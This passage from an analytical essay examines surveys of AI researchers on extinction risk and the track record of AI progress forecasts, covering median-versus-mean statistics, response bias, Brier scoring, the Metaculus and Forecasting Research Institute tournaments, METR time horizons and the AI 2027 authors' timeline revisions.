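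Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines from January 2024 reporting that researchers thought there was a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The 5% was the median, the answer of the middle respondent, though Felton called it a mean. The mean was three times as high because a minority gave very large figures. Most respondents did not give an answer close to 5%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the 1,321 answers to the main version and found that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%.

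In December 2024 the median for the main question was 10%, double that of a year earlier, while the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median can jump like this because respondents prefer round numbers. Suppose that 55 of 100 people answer 5% and 45 answer 10%, which makes the median 5%. If six people then move from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, but the mean rises by only 0.3 points. In the real surveys, too, the share of respondents answering at least 10% was close to half. It was between 41% and 51% in 2023, depending on the version, and 51% in 2024 across the three versions combined, according to Portfolio.hu. In 2024, 26% gave at least 25%. Concern in the group as a whole grew, but it did not come close to doubling.

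The writer Richard Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the 2024 respondents put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. That fairly describes the numbers as forecasts, but about three quarters of respondents agreed that the risk is at least 1%, which many people would consider intolerable for a bridge or an airline.

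It is also unclear what outcome respondents had in mind. AI Impacts chose the broad wording to include futures that effectively end humanity even if some people survive. It concedes that many respondents may have been thinking of these rather than literal extinction, and that some mentioned other disasters in their comments. So "a 10% risk of extinction" misquotes the result. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words. As Portfolio.hu notes, this does not contradict the 10%, because someone can take a remote disaster seriously and still worry more about something closer. In AI Impacts' latest round, 83% thought false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

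### Do unusually small numbers mean what they appear to?

Critics also doubt that people who are not used to probabilities mean 5% when they write it. Such people might mean "very unlikely" and pick a small whole number, when one in a million would be closer to their view. Ezra Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that one group of respondents gave chances of extinction that were lower by a factor of almost a million after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answering in the form "1 in X". A change of that size would turn 5% into about one in 20 million.

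AI Impacts replies that someone who believes in a tiny risk and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which are unlikely to be attempts at writing one in a million. And people who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than everyone else's, when their figures should have been lower if reflection exposed the mistake. These replies make it unlikely that most respondents wrote the wrong number. The broader worry remains, because an example about lightning contains no information about AI and should not have changed anyone's answer. AI Impacts knows of only one such experiment, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

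### Who answered

The share of invited researchers who took part fell from 21% in 2016 to about 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in the latest round. If people who worry about AI are keener to answer, the results will exaggerate concern. For example, suppose that researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as everyone else. They made up 51% of the respondents in 2024, so their true share would be

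(51/2) / (51/2 + 49) = 34%

The median would then fall below 10%, but a third of the field would still give the risk at least that figure.

AI Impacts has several reasons to think the bias is smaller. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts also offered about $50 and sent many reminders, so people had a reason to reply even if they did not care about the subject. In 2022 it sent invitations under different names and logos, including those of organisations known for their concern about AI, and saw no systematic difference in who replied.

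Only about a quarter of respondents answered the version of the extinction question with the 100-year limit, because the others had received a different version. Some critics had also wrongly concluded from this that most respondents skipped the questions about extinction. In 2023, 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey. AI Impacts calculates that the median would have stayed at 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the question had been among the least worried.

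Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole group. This is the paper's best evidence that campaigners did not produce the result, but it also makes it harder to treat the 5% as the product of expert study.

Other differences in who responds shift the results in different directions. In 2023 women were about two thirds as likely to answer as the average invitee, and they expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to answer, but they expected HLMI earlier and gave higher estimates of risk, so a fuller response from them would have moved the results that way.

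The survey's most important gap may be researchers at the companies that build the most advanced systems. Portfolio.hu reports that the survey team thinks these researchers are probably under-represented, because their companies publish less and less at the venues where the team finds people to survey. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, in which the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. With more company researchers, the survey would therefore probably have produced earlier dates. Company researchers see unpublished results, which is a reason to want their answers, but their careers, and often the value of their shares, depend on rapid progress.

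The effect on the risk figures is less certain. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about half. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented, so the interviews can't establish what a typical employee believes.

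Survey answers depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a small poll of a self-selected group, the audience at a public Harvard event on the existential risk of AI. The organisers asked nearly the same question as AI Impacts. Before the event began, the mean answer was 50.5%, three times the mean among researchers in 2023.

The other poll, by the news site Cybernews, asked 103 researchers about dates in October 2026. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought artificial general intelligence already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. Researchers may have brought their dates forward again since December 2024, but the poll cannot show how far AI Impacts' date of 2042 has moved. Its sample was small, and it asked about a system that matches a well-trained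 person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply. Its respondents also included 6% who thought that superintelligence, far beyond the best human experts, already existed.

### Why nobody can score the risk answers

If a forecaster gives a probability for an event with a deadline, anyone can check it afterwards. A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes one such question, on whether an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. The superforecaster will score better if the event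 happens (0.30² = 0.09 against 0.38² = 0.14), and the expert will score better if it does not (0.62² = 0.38 against 0.70² = 0.49).

The main risk question used by AI Impacts has no deadline, so there will never be a year when the 5% estimate can be judged wrong. The version with a 100-year limit can be scored in the 2120s, which is far too late for today's forecasters to learn from the result. Scoring also requires people who are alive and free to do it. They will exist mainly if the catastrophe has not happened, and in that case a forecast of 0% would score best, even if it was reckless in 2023.

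Even a fair score for one event could hardly distinguish the usual answers. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% gives humanity a 95% chance of avoiding it, and someone who says 10% gives a 90% chance. If humanity avoids catastrophe, the likelihood ratio between the two forecasts is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so a reader who had trusted both equally should still trust them almost equally.

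The same people can instead be scored on smaller disasters with nearer dates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, includes some forecasts of this kind. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if the world carried on as usual, where a catastrophe is on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If the 18 were independent, the chance of avoiding all of them would be less than 0.9 to the power 18, or 15%. If no such catastrophe happened by 2030, that would count against the experts, though less than this calculation suggests, because one event could count under several kinds of risk. The experts could also say that the world had not carried on as usual if governments or companies had taken strong precautions.

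A good record of forecasting cyberattacks and financial losses would be only indirect evidence that forecasts of extinction are reliable. Forecasters can learn about cyberattacks and financial losses from many earlier cases, but there is no earlier case of a species losing control of its future to machines it built.

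## How accurate have the forecasts of the past ten years been?

Most of the dates forecast for HLMI are still in the future, but since 2016 forecasters have also predicted smaller things, such as test scores, company revenues and when AI would manage particular tasks. The dates for many of these predictions have passed. Forecasters mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests, but they overestimated some of its effects outside tests and underestimated others.

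### The same 32 tasks in 2016 and 2022

In Grace's 2016 survey, 352 researchers forecast when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. The writer Scott Alexander checked the list in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*, treating the year by which the median researcher gave AI a 50% chance of doing a task as the forecast. By his count, six tasks had come sooner than forecast and six later. The only result outside the researchers' 90% range was for the video game Angry Birds, at which AI had still not beaten the best human players. The researchers had expected AI to be able to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and Alexander judged that year that it could.

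A mostly new group answered the same questions in the summer of 2022 and did much worse. By 2023, AI had done nine of the tasks sooner than the group forecast and none later. It had already done three of the nine before the survey. For example, a program beat champion poker players in 2019, but the median respondent expected this in 2027. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey, could do five more of the tasks, which respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

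The score of nine to nil partly reflects when Alexander did the grading. The earliest date the 2022 group gave for any task was 2024, so in 2023 none of their forecasts could yet have proved too early. Better evidence against the forecasts is that respondents had given eight of the nine tasks less than a 10% chance of being achieved so soon. In well-calibrated forecasts, events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, so only about three of the 32 tasks should have been achieved that early. But five of the nine came from a single product, so the respondents may have made one large mistake rather than five.

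Alexander suspects that respondents in both surveys picked a number of years that sounded right for an easy, medium or hard task. The 2022 survey came six years after the 2016 one, and its date for the typical task was three years later. "Five to ten years" happened to be about right for tasks of medium difficulty in 2016, but it was far too long in 2022. If Alexander is right, some of the 2016 group's accuracy was luck.

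### Tests came early, papers and computing power late

Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts, ran a tournament on AI progress that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) checked the site's combined forecasts for bias. Each forecast spread its probability over a range of possible values. If the forecasts were unbiased, about a tenth of the true values should fall in each tenth of the forecast probability.

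Prieto found no bias overall, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated scores on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare AI systems. They overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers, and perhaps slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies. Prieto doubts that all of these measures are informative about AI. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in any six months depends on when conferences are held.

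Metaculus's numerical forecasts about AI did slightly better than an even spread of probability over the whole range. Prieto measured this with a logarithmic score, which is above zero when a forecast beats the even spread. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero, and the average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. For yes-or-no questions, Alexander cites figures from the forecaster Vasco Grilo showing that Metaculus beat Laplace's rule by 0.88 points on 56 AI questions and by 1.25 points on all 1,373 questions. AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, or Metaculus may ask harder questions about it.

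### Experts against superforecasters

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
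|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The Olympiad result shows that the Brier score penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that one surprise can outweigh a long run of correct forecasts that something will not happen. Because AI did reach the standard, the superforecasters score (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 and the experts (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecast of 50% from someone who knew nothing about the subject would have scored 0.25. Had AI failed, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007, both nearly perfect.

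The experts did better on AI, but that doesn't show that specialists generally forecast their own subject better. In the same tournament, the median climate expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The climate experts also expected machines to capture nearly twice as much carbon dioxide from the air as superforecasters did, and both groups' figures were more than thirty times too high. In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate only on AI. Over all the resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

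Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the rule that extended the trend.

### A year-ahead survey that did better

The research institute Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts that 421 people made for 2025 in a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Most of the forecasters came through the site's newsletter and social media. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, much sooner than the average researcher did. Many also gave ranges that they thought were 80% likely to contain the answer.

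| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that held the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
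| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who named technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The forecasts of test scores were good, although the one for FrontierMath was accurate partly because errors cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% above it.

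The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but that explains only part of the error. At the end of 2024, the three companies were earning revenue at a rate of about $6.4 billion a year. Even from that base, the doubling or tripling in a year that many respondents expected would have given $19 billion at most. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, to about $31 billion.

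On a separate question, the median respondent gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", and OpenAI did raise it. A similar question about persuasion was never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category.

The forecasts of the institute's expert panel on AI, a different group, were further behind actual progress. At the end of 2025 the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a test of difficult programming, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% just after the survey closed, five years ahead of the forecast. A reader pointed out in a comment on the article that the test then had only 15 problems. The forecast for 2026 therefore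 amounted to two correct answers. GPT-5.2 gave five, and earlier models had solved three between them. The experts were clearly too cautious, but the test is too small to show by how much.

### AI 2027 and its authors' marks

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a small research group called the AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which AI systems develop better successors and overtake people within about three years. The group included numerical predictions so that others could check them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group's own assessment, estimates that measurable progress had gone at roughly 65% of the forecast pace.

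If a scenario places an event *m* months after publication and progress continues at a fraction *v* of the expected pace, the event arrives after *m*/*v* months. An event that the scenario placed in December 2027, 32 months after publication, would come after 49 months at 65% of the expected pace, in May 2029. At 75%, it would come in late 2028. This assumes that later progress lags the scenario as much as it did in the first year, which nobody has measured.

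The average also covers very different results. The scenario put the best score on SWE-bench Verified at 85% by the middle of 2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* found a score of 82% at the end of September, which was close. One of the graders explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that a low mark for how much AI speeds up research came mostly from a revised estimate of the starting level, not from slow progress since. The grader also noted that revenue was ahead of the scenario. So the 65% depends on which measures the authors counted, how they weighted them and what they now think was true in 2025.

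### Todd's comparison

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared how well several groups had forecast AI progress over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most and AI experts less so, while company leaders had expected it somewhat too early. Todd suggests that readers who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done quite well. He also cites a later estimate by the AI Futures Project that events had moved at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which makes that scenario one of the more accurate forecasts he looked at.

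| Measure | Who forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
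| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | *AI 2027* | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd made his own forecasts in 2025, when progress had recently sped up and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends, but the new trend continued. He also thinks he misread low scores. If a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a test on which AI still does badly may be closer to solved than it looks.

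AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. Each of those problems carried a million-dollar prize. Todd gave a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids, though mathematicians may take years to confirm it. In late November the newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If either proof stands, the survey's median forecast was about 28 years too late.

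Some forecasts of the same event look much better than others only because of how the question was put. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. If the Navier–Stokes proof holds, that forecast would earn a Brier score of 0.16, although nothing in it suggests that the experts expected a solution within about a year. A forecaster quoted in *2025 in AI predictions* gave a 60% chance that a particular series of OpenAI models would do it in 2025. He was wrong and scores 0.36, but if the proof holds, he missed the date by less than a year.

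### Dated claims that came too early

Todd's favourable verdict on company leaders conflicts with how some of their best-known claims turned out. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), the AI Forecast Ledger's website tracking prominent predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and judged four wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to surpass radiologists by 2021. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code. The one success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

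One success in five is not a fair estimate of how often AI forecasts come true, because the website collects the most attention-grabbing predictions and six others had not yet been settled. Bold claims with near dates are also the first that anyone can check.

In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. His claim combined a forecast about reading scans with a conclusion about jobs, and the conclusion was clearly wrong. The number of American radiologists grew by 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and hospitals remained short of them.

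In a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), Hinton gave two reasons for his mistake. He had not foreseen that cheaper readings would lead doctors to order more scans, and he had modelled the profession on a former student who only read scans and never talked to patients. For example, if AI lets each radiologist read 50% more scans and lower prices double the number of scans, hospitals need 2/1.5 = 1.33 times as many radiologists, even if the software works exactly as Hinton expected.

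Amodei's forecast about code missed its date by less, at least at his own company, Anthropic. According to the Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, said in January 2026 that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, puts the share at over 80% of the code merged in May. Both figures are a poor guide to how much code AI writes elsewhere, because Anthropic sells a coding program. Amodei has since forecast that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish within six to 12 months of January 2026.

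Self-driving cars had a similar history. In April 2019 Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in June 2025, in part of Austin and with an employee in each car. Yet by the end of 2020 its competitor Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver in and around Phoenix. The technology worked in one place about when Musk expected, but deploying a million cars also required it to work elsewhere, cheaply and with regulators' permission.

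### Tests and the economy

Hinton, Altman and Musk all wrongly expected the economy to change soon after a machine could do a task. The commentator Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, argues that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, but that those who predicted it would transform the world have not been right so far. Todd agrees that AI has not yet transformed the economy. Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none.

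AI companies' revenue complicates this picture because it is an economic measure that even enthusiasts underestimated. But revenue doesn't measure how much customers benefit. A firm may spend heavily on AI because it hopes for results later or fears falling behind. Observer describes a similar contrast among AI agents, which had improved greatly at research and coding, while OpenAI's shopping tool produced disappointing results in a trial with Walmart.

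Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that tests overstate what AI can do even in research. He compares forecasts built on test results with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time at OpenAI grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or the trend in tests had implied. Naam attributes this to test designers choosing tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which are less common in real work. His evidence covers a few months at two companies, but it concerns the kind of work that *AI 2027* relies on for its fastest progress. A forecaster could therefore predict test results correctly and still expect automated research too early.

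### How much the scores prove

Most of the scored forecasts looked only a year or two ahead. Prieto found no sign that accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, but he compared only forecasts of under a year with those of about two years. The evidence that superforecasters are skilled covers a similar period. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could judge events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could judge events 60 days ahead. That is a large advantage, but it is little evidence of skill at forecasting events twenty years away.

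The results are also far from independent. A better language model usually raises many test scores at once, so a forecaster who misjudges the next model will be wrong on all of them. In the 2022 tournament, multiplying each group's four AI probabilities gives about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by a likelihood ratio of about 65. If they all followed from one surprise, the ratio would be closer to that of the groups' average probabilities, 24.6% to 9.7%, or about 2.5. The true ratio lies between these two, and the lower one would justify only a mild preference for the experts.

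A forecast can look wrong because the test was flawed. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 88%, but the actual score was 81%. Epoch AI was puzzled by the gap and doubted that faulty problems explained it. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. With about 82 faulty problems, a model that solved everything correctly could have scored only about 84% unless it had seen the expected answers in training. The forecasters may have judged the models' ability well but underestimated the flaws in the test.

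Many of the graders have an interest in the result. The *AI 2027* team graded its own scenario and also helped to write Epoch AI's review. Todd graded himself too, though he reported two clear misses. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written an earlier forecast in 2021, covering the next five years. Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo had got everything right, then listed exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy, both earlier than Kokotajlo had forecast, and the wave of AI propaganda he expected did not arrive.

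Someone with a stake in a forecast can still grade it honestly, and grading it openly lets others dispute the verdict. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict. It grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, and finds three predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. A prediction graded "on track" should not count as a success before its date arrives, because that grade is itself a forecast.

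### Does accuracy on milestones carry over to HLMI?

Nobody has shown that people who are more accurate on short-term questions also make better long-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute compared how accurate people were on its short-term questions with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. Those long-range forecasts were about risk rather than dates. Epoch AI's review did look at dates, comparing people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group forecast the 2025 test scores slightly better, but if the two groups were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 39% of the time. One year of scores therefore gives no reason to prefer either group's dates.

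People who forecast the same test scores can still hold different bridging assumptions. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who expects HLMI to take several decades. An important disagreement between them is about how closely test scores track progress towards HLMI, and better forecasts of the scores cannot settle it.

Researchers face the same problem with AI forecasting systems. One won a seasonal Metaculus competition in September 2026, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that researchers still need to learn how much the performance of such systems drops on less ordinary questions. About a year earlier, AI forecasters had done significantly worse when asked how one event would change the chance of another.

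Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also answered a question that bears more directly on HLMI, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favour. If he does not, it will be 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09, in the superforecasters' favour, which is only weak evidence about which group to trust.

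## What has moved the timelines of forecasting platforms and modellers since 2022?

People who model AI progress have revised their forecast dates several times since 2022. Unlike Simon and Good, they usually publish their reasons, so readers can check whether each revision was prompted by a new result or by something else.

The best-known model of the early 2020s was Ajeya Cotra's. In 2020 she estimated how much computation it would take to train a general AI, using the brain and other biological quantities as guides, and projected when someone could afford that much. Her dates centred on the 2050s, and by 2022 she had moved to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that her premises were mostly right and her date about twenty years too late. But general AI does not exist yet, so this conclusion rests only on a comparison with newer forecasts. In 2023 Tom Davidson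 added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, and the median moved from 2053 to 2043, mainly because of this change in the model.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Since 2025 modellers have relied heavily on a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Ordinary tests are poor for tracking long trends, because AI soon gets nearly everything right and researchers have to switch to a harder test. METR put easy and hard tasks on one scale by timing human experts on them. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes tasks ranging from software steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds to research problems on which an expert can make progress in eight hours.

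For each AI model, METR fits a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths. If *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, its chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is roughly

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is *h*. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 it was 4 hours 49 minutes, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that at 80% success the figure drops to 27 minutes. Those two numbers give a *k* of about 0.58, so the curve is quite flat, and the model should still complete about 43% of eight-hour tasks. METR's upper estimate for the same model was over 20 hours, which it put down to limited test data.

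METR originally found that time horizons doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or tenfold growth a year, but says this could be an artefact. Even so, forecasters now have a measured rate of progress, which Simon did not have in 1957.

To get a date, a forecaster also needs *R*, the horizon at which a machine could replace human programmers. With a doubling time *D*, Moravec's formula for hardware becomes

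date = *t* + *D* × log₂(*R* / *h*)

Nobody has measured *R*. The table shows what the wait would be, in months, from an 80% horizon of one hour, counting a year as 2,000 working hours. In the last column, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Required horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doublings that get shorter |
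|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 69 | 50 | 29 |
| 1 year | 60 | 44 | 27 |

The shape of the curve matters more than the required horizon. If doublings keep getting shorter at this rate, the horizon becomes infinite in 40 months. The blogger titotal criticised the use of such curves in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The modellers paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding some mistakes, but still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

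The starting point is also uncertain, because time horizons depend on the kind of task. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, horizons are about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy to check as on METR's tasks, and a third to a half as long on typical internal tasks at AI companies. If horizons double every four months, starting from the easy-to-check tasks instead of METR's makes the forecast date 17 months earlier, and starting from the internal tasks makes it four to six months later.

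This gives a date for replacing programmers. To get a date for HLMI, a forecaster must also assume that machines that can program will soon do AI research, and that automated research will soon produce machines that can do everything else, including physical work. METR's chart contains no evidence for either step. Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that METR's study provided little evidence about general AI, except against the most aggressive forecasts.

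### Four revisions in nineteen months

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts four times since it published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Press reports often treat its milestones as one event, but they differ:

- An Automated Coder is good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
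- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It comes closest to HLMI, but the definition leaves out physical work.

The table gives the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought each milestone as likely as not.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 model | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
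| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Lifland's median forecast for fully autonomous coding moved about two years later with the December 2025 model. In April 2025 it had been 2030, for a slightly harder coding milestone, and by August 2026 it was back at the start of 2030. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported that the team had moved fully autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s, but 2027 was the date in a scenario that ran faster than its authors' median forecasts.

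The Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, called the coding milestone AGI and attributed the delay to shortages of electricity, data centres and chips. In its own announcement, the team attributed the delay mainly to a change in its model. It now expected AI to speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated. The change came at the end of a year in which measured horizons had risen quickly.

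In the spring the dates moved earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) listed four reasons in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They had switched to METR's revised set of tasks and added three new AI models to the data. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also cut the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

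The first three reasons rest on measurements, but the last, Kokotajlo's lower requirement, is a change to a bridging assumption. In the simple formula above, his faster doubling time brings the date 19 months nearer and the lower requirement another 6, so most of his revision followed evidence that others could check.

### Three methods and one set of guesses

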